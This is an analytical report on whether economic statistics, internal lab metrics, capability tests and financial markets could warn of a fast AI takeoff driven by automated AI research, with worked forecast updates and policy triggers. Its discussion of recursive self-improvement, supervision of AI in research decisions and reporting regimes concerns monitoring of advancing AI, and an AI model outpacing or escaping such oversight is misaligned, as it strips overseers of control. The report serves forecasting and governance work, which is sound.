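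The signal might appear sooner in comparisons between industries, since a boom or recession that affects all of them partly cancels out. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared US industries' productivity with their trends before 2020. Where the share of workers using AI was ten percentage points higher, productivity had grown 2.9 points more from 2022 to 2025. They found a similar pattern in Europe. They found no clear link there between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI, which makes it less likely that the adopting industries had always grown faster. They don't claim to have shown that AI was the cause, and Soto and colleagues found fairly steady trends both in industries more exposed to AI and in those less exposed.

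Bick and colleagues found no clear link with total employment in an industry, but there may be one with employment among its youngest workers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other workers. This group is too small to change total national employment much.

Someone who looked closely could probably find an early signal, but not in the headline figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* covers the year to the third quarter of 2026, and 2.1% is close to the average since 1947. A clear difference between industries would show that AI was having an effect, but not that a takeoff had started, because the same difference would appear if AI were spreading slowly over decades.

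### How long diffusion takes

Past technologies took much longer than 24 months to affect productivity. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* divides a technology's early history into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. Getting from breakthrough to product took 14 years for electricity but six each for computing and AI. Getting from product to mass standard has consistently taken about four years. For example, the Apple II came out in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981, while GPT-2 came out in 2019 and ChatGPT in 2022.

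Even after a technology becomes a mass standard, it has to change how people work before it affects productivity. For computers this took about another 14 years, until the mid-1990s. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, electricity sped up productivity growth in American manufacturing in the years after the First World War, more than 35 years after Edison opened his first power station in New York. *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT* quotes the economist Paul David's explanation that factories built for water and steam power still worked, so it didn't pay to replace them.

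People have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted computers or the internet. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that nearly 40% of US adults under 65 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer after three. At work, AI reached about 44% adoption in a third of the time computers took, according to the *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

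Most of this use is light. Workers spend only 5.3% of their hours using generative AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls its adoption "widespread but shallow", because in most occupations that use it, fewer than half of the workers do. It isn't clear that use at work is still growing. The tracker's figure rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026, then fell to 40.5% in August, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that other surveys disagree about the direction.

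Christiano's test uses world output, which could respond later than US output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts AI adoption above 50% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates but below 10% in many poorer countries.

Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effect on total US productivity was still small three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, so the diffusion lag, counted from that release, is at least 42 months. With a 42-month lag, the warning would come four months too late in the growth-led case and 15 months too late in the middle case.

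This is probably too pessimistic about later systems. ChatGPT could do far less in 2022 than current models can, so part of the wait was for better AI rather than for adoption. Companies that already pay for AI can switch to a better model in a day. But even if highly capable systems helped with their own deployment, regulation, liability and the need to reorganize work would remain obstacles. No earlier technology of this importance spread through the economy within a year or two, so the 12 and 24 months in the table are optimistic unless AI spreads faster than those technologies did.

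AI companies adopt their own systems much faster. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. The time AI saved across the US economy hardly changed between May and August. If this gap persists, AI research could be fully automated when the diffusion lag for everyone else has barely begun.

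### How long governments take to respond

Even a positive warning time may be too short to use. The table compares the warning times with some well-known government responses.

| Response | Start and end | Time taken | Cases with enough warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue | Lehman's bankruptcy to the law, September to October 2008 | 18 days | Growth-led and middle |
| US COVID-19 relief law | National emergency to the law, March 2020 | 2 weeks | Growth-led and middle |
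| Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine program | Launch to first authorized vaccine, May to December 2020 | 7 months | Growth-led, and middle with one-month detection |
| Dodd-Frank Act on US financial regulation | Lehman's bankruptcy to the law, September 2008 to July 2010 | 22 months | Growth-led only |
| EU AI Act | Proposal to entry into force, April 2021 to August 2024 | 39 months | None |

Congress could act within weeks in 2008 and 2020 because it was mostly sending out money through agencies and banks that already existed. That is encouraging for a government that has to support workers who lose their jobs to AI. Controlling the AI systems themselves would be more like the two slowest examples, since a government might need new legal powers, technical standards and inspectors. Adopting the AI Act took the EU more than twice as long as the entire 17-month takeoff, and many of the act's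 rules took effect only later.

Chan and colleagues warn that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, so governments have to start before the dangerous capabilities exist. Preparation can make a short warning useful. If a government had already passed an emergency law and trained people to enforce it, activating the law might take only weeks, and the three months in the middle case would be enough.

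### When economic data give a usable warning

Economic data give enough warning to act on if

**length of takeoff + head start > diffusion lag + detection delay + response time**

where the head start is how long the AI that moves the economy has been spreading before takeoff begins. With the middle case's lag and delay and no head start, a response that takes as long as the Dodd-Frank Act requires a takeoff of more than 24 + 9 + 22, or 55 months. On Davidson's estimates, and on those of Lifland at the AI Futures Project, a takeoff that long is less likely than not.

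Changing any term in this inequality by a month has the same effect, so the most uncertain term matters most. That is probably the length of takeoff. Davidson's estimates imply a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 20% chance that it lasts more than ten. If it lasts less than a year, a 12-month diffusion lag alone leaves no time for a warning, unless weaker AI had started spreading earlier. If it lasts more than ten years, even a five-year lag and a nine-month detection delay leave over four years of warning.

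Between these extremes, the diffusion lag usually matters more than the detection delay. In the middle case, better statistics could add at most nine months of warning, while a lag as long as the one since ChatGPT's release would remove 18. The detection delay matters just as much if AI's first effect on growth is small, because forecasters could then need years of data to see it.

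## What calm economic data should do to a forecast

US growth and employment look fairly ordinary, and some economists and forecasters conclude from this that transformative AI can't be near. The figures give that conclusion some support, but how much depends on what they would look like if transformative AI were close. In a fast takeoff, they could look ordinary until the takeoff was nearly over.

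### The argument from ordinary growth

Nordhaus concluded from six tests that no economic singularity was near. He also expected that the economy would "flash warning signals" and people would have time to prepare before machines took nearly all income away from workers.

That expectation comes partly from Nordhaus's model. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation, in which technology improves by a steady 10% a year and growth speeds up only gradually, so the statistics would move early. Nordhaus mentions that superintelligent machines might automate tasks faster than people invent new ones, but he calls this highly speculative, and his tests aren't designed to detect it in advance.

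In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that slow adoption doesn't explain AI's small economic effect. Companies routinely hire skilled immigrants, who quickly become productive. An AI as capable as a person would be even easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. An employer could also copy an AI worker that had proved good, avoiding the risk of a new human hire. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would spend trillions on such AI. Patel estimated that AI companies' revenue was about ten thousand times too small and concluded that the models lacked the necessary abilities.

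This is a good argument that human-level AI had not arrived by December 2025, but it is much weaker evidence of how far away it was. Patel himself expects human-level AI within a decade or two. The rapid spread he describes would start only once the AI existed, so the economy could look much the same eighteen months before its arrival as twenty years before.

To show that transformative AI is not near, and not just that it hasn't arrived, the argument also needs Christiano's premise that slightly weaker AI comes first and is nearly as useful. If that is true and useful AI spreads quickly, growth should pick up years before AI becomes transformative, so a lack of faster growth is real evidence that transformative AI is not near. I think the argument is strongest when it combines these two premises. It fails if, as Kokotajlo suggests, AI develops dangerous abilities before profitable ones.

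If companies would take years to make use of powerful AI, economic figures would look ordinary for years whether or not powerful AI was close, so calm data would not show that it was far off. People who cite slow adoption as a reason to relax therefore have less reason to be reassured by calm data.

### A worked update

A forecaster can weigh calm data by asking how likely they are under each hypothesis:

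**new probability = old probability × chance of calm data if the hypothesis is true ÷ overall chance of calm data**

The numbers below are made up for illustration. "Soon" could mean within five years.

| Hypothesis | Old probability | Chance of calm data | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI soon, fast takeoff | 25% | 0.90 | 0.225 | 28% |
| Transformative AI soon, slow takeoff | 25% | 0.40 | 0.100 | 12.5% |
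| Transformative AI later | 50% | 0.95 | 0.475 | 59% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.800 | 100% |

Calm data are likely before a fast takeoff because the economy hasn't started to change. They are less likely before a slow takeoff, but still possible because noise can hide the early stages. One would also normally expect calm data if transformative AI is a long way off.

Calm data lower the probability of transformative AI soon from 50% to about 41%, so the forecaster should be somewhat reassured. But the whole fall comes from slow takeoff. The probability of a fast takeoff soon, which such data can't warn of, rises from 25% to 28%, and its share of the total probability of transformative AI soon rises from 50% to about 69%.

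Further calm data have the same effect. If the forecaster got three calm readings in a row and treated them as independent, the probability of slow takeoff would fall below 3%, while that of fast takeoff would still be 29%. Real readings aren't independent, because the same noise or slow adoption can hide a change for several years. The probability of slow takeoff should therefore fall less than this.

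The result depends heavily on the 0.40. Someone who thinks companies would be slow to adopt even very capable AI might put it at 0.85, and then "soon" falls only to 48%. Someone who thinks weaker AI would noticeably raise growth before any takeoff, even a fast one, might use 0.40 for both kinds of takeoff. "Soon" then falls to 30%, and fast takeoff's share of it stays at half. Because these two people disagree about how AI would affect the economy, they can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same GDP release.

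### If productivity growth clearly rose

In the same example, a clear rise in productivity growth has a 10% chance of appearing before a fast takeoff, a 60% chance before a slow one, and a 5% chance if transformative AI comes later. Seeing one would raise the probability of "soon" from 50% to 87.5%, with slow takeoff alone at 75%. A rise moves the forecast much more than calm data does because the forecaster already gave calm data an 80% chance.

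That conclusion is too strong if something else could easily have raised productivity. Suppose the chance of a rise is 0.30 both before a fast takeoff and if transformative AI comes later, and 0.70 before a slow takeoff. A rise would then increase the probability that transformative AI comes soon to only 62.5%. Calm data would still lower it to about 42%, close to the figure in the earlier example. Allowing for other causes therefore weakens the evidence from a rise far more than the evidence from calm data.

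Productivity gains can have many other causes, including data center construction. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero after excluding the effect of such investment, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly.

Changes in the mix of workers can also raise measured productivity. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and ten produce $40, for an average of $94. If five of the lower-paid group leave the country, the average rises to almost $97. Productivity has risen 3%, although no worker produces more and total output has fallen. The Nightly reports that tighter immigration policy and a sharp decline in temporary jobs have both pushed up measured productivity in this way.

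Even if AI were clearly the cause, higher productivity would show that AI had spread widely, but not that AI research was speeding up.

### US productivity in late 2026

On December 8, 2026, BLS raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. Almost all the revision came from higher output. If the trend were still about 2.1% and quarterly growth varied as it did from 1990 to 2019, roughly one quarter in seven would be this strong.

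Growth over the year was only 2.4%, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. In the illustrative update, that counts as calm.

The longer comparison looks more promising but is still weak evidence of an AI effect. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. With the usual noise, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in nine even if the trend had never changed, and three of the years since 2019 came before ChatGPT.

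Part of the improvement came from revised estimates of hours worked. Early in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered those estimates for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 without changing its output estimates. Mainly as a result, its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0% a year to 2.2%.

CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* objects that falling hours worked have driven the recent productivity gains, as they did in 2009, whereas rising output drove the 1990s acceleration from its first year. This objection fits the latest figures less well, because output rose by 2.6% and hours by 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

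The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He took this as a sign that companies were starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI. BLS now puts the 2025 figure at 2.3%, and Brynjolfsson said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

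### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known sign of change in the labor market concerns people aged 22 to 25. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), which is the gap reported in the August 2026 version of the study. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

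Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and the exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat from the others before ChatGPT. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies and computer occupations.

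In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no comparable damage. They used the household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking. Counting them adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase.

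Both studies could be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a restaurant manager widens the gap in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. The household survey is also much smaller than ADP's sample, so it could miss a modest effect. A 19% gap in certain jobs is far less severe than a general collapse in work for young people.

The gap should change a forecast of transformative AI only slightly, because AI that could do junior office work and little else would also produce it. Suppose, again for illustration, that such a gap has a 70% chance of appearing before a slow takeoff and a 50% chance otherwise. Adding the gap to the calm data raises the probability of a slow takeoff from 12.5% to about 17%, and the probability of "soon" from 41% to 43%.

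### What economists and AI specialists expect

The most detailed evidence on how economists think AI will affect growth comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and coauthors. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They forecast growth both overall and assuming rapid AI progress by 2030.

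The rapid scenario is extreme. AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today. These are the median forecasts of annual US growth:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
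| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even the AI specialists' forecast of 5.3% growth a year is far below the 19% needed to double output in four years, though some of them expect well above 10%. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. They most often cited slow and uneven adoption as their reason for expecting modest growth from such powerful technology.

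If the economists are right, calm data are very weak evidence about how close powerful AI is. Rapid progress would raise growth by only 0.8 percentage points over their overall forecast for 2025 to 2029. Given the usual quarterly swings in GDP, it would take about 13 years to distinguish that difference from noise. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual ranges, the 10th to 90th percentile range for growth to 2030 was 1.2% to 6.4% in the rapid scenario and 0.7% to 4.6% overall. If one treats these ranges roughly as bell curves around the median forecasts, five years of 2.5% growth would lower the chance of the rapid scenario only from 14% to about 10%.

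The economists may be underestimating the effect, since no economy has yet had the kind of AI described in the rapid scenario. Only about 3% of the experts invited to the survey completed it, and those who did disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would come. Other economists are worried despite the calm figures. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 200 of them signed a statement in July warning that AI could become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy much faster than the Industrial Revolution did. The signers included Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate known for his skepticism about AI's effect on productivity.

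If the surveyed economists are right, the labor market would give a clearer signal than GDP. They expect 59.3% of adults to be working or looking for work at the start of 2030 if AI advances rapidly, and 61.5% if it advances slowly. This share normally changes little from year to year and has not been below 60% in any month since the 1970s.

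## Signals that could come earlier than official statistics

In the 17-month software intelligence explosion, economic data came 16 months too late, mostly because AI needed time to spread. A signal that changed before AI spread would avoid that wait. If it showed the full automation of AI research on the first day and took three months to reach a government, that government would have 14 months of warning.

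Earlier signals than official statistics could come from measurements inside AI companies, tests of what AI systems can do, or financial markets. These sources differ in how early they change, who can see them and how easily they can be misread. They also support different conclusions about what has happened so far.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics for companies to track. The table lists five, with the probable effect of automation on each and another possible cause of that effect.

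| Metric | Probable effect of automation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | Computers take more of the budget and salaries take less | Larger experiments or more expensive chips |
| Researchers' use of time | Less time writing code, more time checking AI's work | A move to a different kind of research |
| Distribution of computing power | More of it runs AI systems that do research | AI systems that run for a long time and achieve little |
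| Number of researchers | Progress continues without more staff | A hiring freeze |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI helps choose which large projects go ahead | Managers who trust AI too early |

Suppose a company spends $4 billion a year on researchers and $6 billion on computers for research, so the capital share is 60%. If it triples its spending on computers and hires nobody, the share rises to 82%. The new computers might be running automated researchers or bigger experiments that people designed. The distribution of computing power would show which, so Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together.

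The easiest method is to ask staff how much AI helps them, but people are bad at judging this. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered that programmers in METR's 2025 trial had badly misjudged how much AI helped them.

A controlled trial is more reliable, but it gets harder to run as AI improves. In February 2026, METR reported that its follow-up trial had produced unreliable data because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refused probably benefited the most from AI, so the trial probably understated how much AI sped developers up.

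### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported in 2026

Anthropic's figures show the fastest change. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

Two data points, 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August, are too few to forecast how much research AI will soon do with only high-level supervision. This share would reach 90% around September 2027 if it kept rising by five percentage points a month, or around January 2027 if it followed an S-shaped curve, as the adoption of new technologies often does. The share could also rise without AI replacing any human work. If researchers did 100 units of work as before and AI added 35 units that nobody would otherwise have done, AI's share would be 26%.

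OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until June, its AI agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices.

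People still steered much of this work. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were each running a record number of experiments, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these numbers suggest.

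By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report from Google DeepMind, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed by AI's contribution. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true, because AI could be doing a lot of useful research while the pace of progress stays the same, for example if good ideas are getting harder to find. An interview remark without a number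 is weak evidence that the pace changed in a month.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (summarized in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

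The public can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Anthropic's statements also differed by audience. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below twofold and called it plausible that the true figure was above twofold.

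Someone who looked only at released models could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models' scores fit a single jump in spring 2026 followed by progress at the old rate. The faster trend becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, so the measurements that change earliest are visible mostly to the AI companies.

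The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power, and that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50% once this is counted. The cause matters for forecasts because a speed-up that depends on buying more computers could end when the money runs out, whereas AI systems that are better at research could keep improving their successors.

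### Why more code need not mean faster progress

A company can produce far more code without making much faster progress, because coding is only one part of research. By mid-2026, Anthropic's contributors were producing about eight times as much code as before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this might mean for their research output, stressing that some of his colleagues disagree with him. The formula in METR's version of his note (2026) is

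**U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))**

Here U is the increase in a researcher's output, g is how much AI speeds up coding, and β is the share of time researchers originally spent coding. As in the earlier models, σ measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another.

Nobody has measured g directly, but the formula links it to the eightfold increase in code. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to U = 8^β. For researchers who used to spend half their time on coding, this gives √8, or about 2.8. The estimate hardly changes if σ is 0.5 or 2.

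Faster researchers still need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

**(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45**

With computing power held constant, 2.8 times as much research labor makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast. So if software accounts for half of all AI progress, as Forethought assumed, an eightfold increase in code could make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

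Even this assumes that the additional code is as useful as the old code. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has argued that engineers might be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

Companies and outside researchers also disagree about how much more productive staff must become to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's staff reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about five times, and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight. How close a reported fourfold gain is to doubling AI progress therefore depends on which estimate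 is right.

### Proposals for mandatory reporting

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues argued that governments should consider requiring companies to report standard measures of research automation. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so most of the relevant data stays inside the company. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but they choose different measures and leave gaps. Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what to report.

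Companies would report to governments and independent auditors on how much research AI does, how fast software is improving, and whether computing power or long training runs are holding progress back. They would also report how they supervise AI systems that take part in important research decisions, and any incidents involving those systems. Chan and colleagues suggest going further at the leading companies, perhaps by placing inspectors inside them, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

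Cunningham and colleagues want similar data, above all on how fast companies' algorithms improve, how companies divide research spending between people and different uses of computers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These data would make their estimate of the feedback loop more precise. By their rough calculation, a one-point rise in a general index of AI capability has recently raised research productivity by about 9%, and self-sustaining acceleration would require about 15%.

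OpenAI agrees that companies should have to track their progress publicly. It is harder to decide how much detail they should publish, because the most informative numbers could also help competitors. Confidential reports to government would avoid this problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments could publish industry-wide totals, but these could hide the start of a takeoff. If one of three equally large companies doubled its pace and the other two didn't change, the average would rise by only a third.

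### Time horizons and other capability tests

Anyone can run a capability test on a released model without the company's cooperation. The best known is METR's time horizon, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then has an AI model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

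The time horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, when it reached about 50 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reached at least 16 hours. That is a little over four doublings in about 14 months, or about one every three months.

The 16 hours were also near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) had already warned in April that the time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete. This is a serious weakness in a warning signal, because if AI starts to improve much faster, it will exhaust the existing tasks sooner, and testers will then have to find harder ones and pay experts to spend days or weeks on them.

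A long time horizon also doesn't mean that a company can leave AI unsupervised for that long, because half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail. In March 2026, when Chan and colleagues published their metrics, the longest tasks that any model could complete 80% of the time took people about an hour and ten minutes. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Real projects often have neither, as criticism of the test, such as Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, has emphasized. Code can pass every automated test and still be too messy for the program's maintainers to accept.

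The scores can accelerate for reasons other than automated research. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score, and Epoch AI found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when companies started training models to reason at length before answering. A forecaster who treated a doubled pace as a sign of takeoff would have warned of one then, well before AI was doing much research. In another analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of capability.

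Estimates of a recent acceleration depend heavily on where the analyst starts the new trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's calculations after Mythos Preview. Progress became 1.9 times as fast if the new trend starts with Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, because a single large jump then dominates a very short trend. Analysts need several more models to tell a faster trend from one unusually good release. But new models now come out every few months, so this takes much less time than the years needed to detect a small change in GDP growth.

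### Real interest rates

Financial markets could in principle move before a powerful AI system exists, because prices depend on what investors expect. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and those who expect to die by then have even less. If many investors expected either outcome, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation).

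A standard economic formula expresses this as

**real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction**

where θ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, θ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that the economy would grow by 30% a year, it would be 31%.

Investors' uncertainty makes the signal from bond yields much weaker. Suppose there is a probability *p* that, by the time a bond matures, its owner will be dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. The bond's value today then falls by at most a fraction *p*, so if it matures in T years, its yield rises by at most −ln(1 − p) ÷ T.

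| Probability of explosive growth or extinction before the bond matures | Largest rise in a 10-year yield | Largest rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If investors put even a 20% chance on such an event within ten years, the 10-year rate could rise by about two percentage points, which would be easy to notice. But real rates also move for ordinary reasons. The US 30-year real rate rose from slightly below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of the year, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. In the formula, that rise corresponds to a probability of almost 40%.

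Chow, Halperin and Mazlish supported the theory with data from countries that issue inflation-linked bonds, where real rates have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. For the effect of extinction risk, they relied partly on older studies, which found that people who feared nuclear war saved less. They concluded from the low real rates at the time that investors did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

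One objection is that investors could be wrong. Chow and his coauthors reply that anyone who knew better could bet on higher rates and profit once other investors changed their minds, even before AI arrived. That is a fair reply for a hedge fund, but few people can hold a losing bet for ten years, and almost nobody can borrow as cheaply as a government. AI could also push rates down if workers who fear losing their jobs save more.

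In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard economic model, this means investors became less optimistic about growth or came to think extreme outcomes were less likely.

The 30-year real rate has nevertheless risen by roughly 0.9 percentage points, from the end of 2022 to about 2.5% in late 2025. If AI explained the whole increase, the rise would correspond to a probability of about one in four, but heavy government borrowing is at least as plausible a cause.

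Real interest rates are available daily and aren't revised later. But they wouldn't respond to a breakthrough that a company kept secret, because investors wouldn't know about it.

### Revenue and share prices

AI companies' revenue rises after their systems become more capable, but before there is a measurable effect on GDP. Customers pay as soon as they find a system useful, even if they take years to reorganize their work around it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up partly because Anthropic's share of the revenue was increasing.

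Growth has since slowed. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026, to $17 billion, after rising 144% in the second quarter. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year. In December, Fortune put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier. The two companies' combined revenue was close to $120 billion a year, or a little over 0.1% of world output. Christiano thought takeoff would very likely be slow if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI became transformative.

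Revenue can understate or overstate an AI company's progress. A company that used its best systems for research instead of selling them could improve its AI quickly while its sales stayed flat. A different accounting method can also raise the reported figure. In September, news reports put OpenAI's annual revenue at $70 billion, but Axios later learned that this figure counted sales through partners in full, which OpenAI's usual figure does not.

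Share prices respond faster than revenue, and Kokotajlo prefers the market value of leading AI projects to GDP as a measure of progress. But a share price reflects the profits investors expect, which depend on competition, borrowing costs and regulation as well as on what AI can do. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip stocks fell by a quarter in October and November 2026. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

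The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5. On the same day, METR published its finding that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

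## Choosing between economic and capability triggers for policy

A government with a good early signal can still lose months arguing over how to respond. A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that starts an action when a measure crosses a stated level. It shortens the response time because most of the argument can happen before the situation is urgent.

### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger specifies what to measure, the level at which to act, who checks whether that level has been reached, what they then do, and when they stop. A promise to "help workers if AI causes serious unemployment" specifies only the action, and only vaguely. After layoffs began, officials would still have to agree on what counts as serious unemployment and how many of the layoffs AI had caused.

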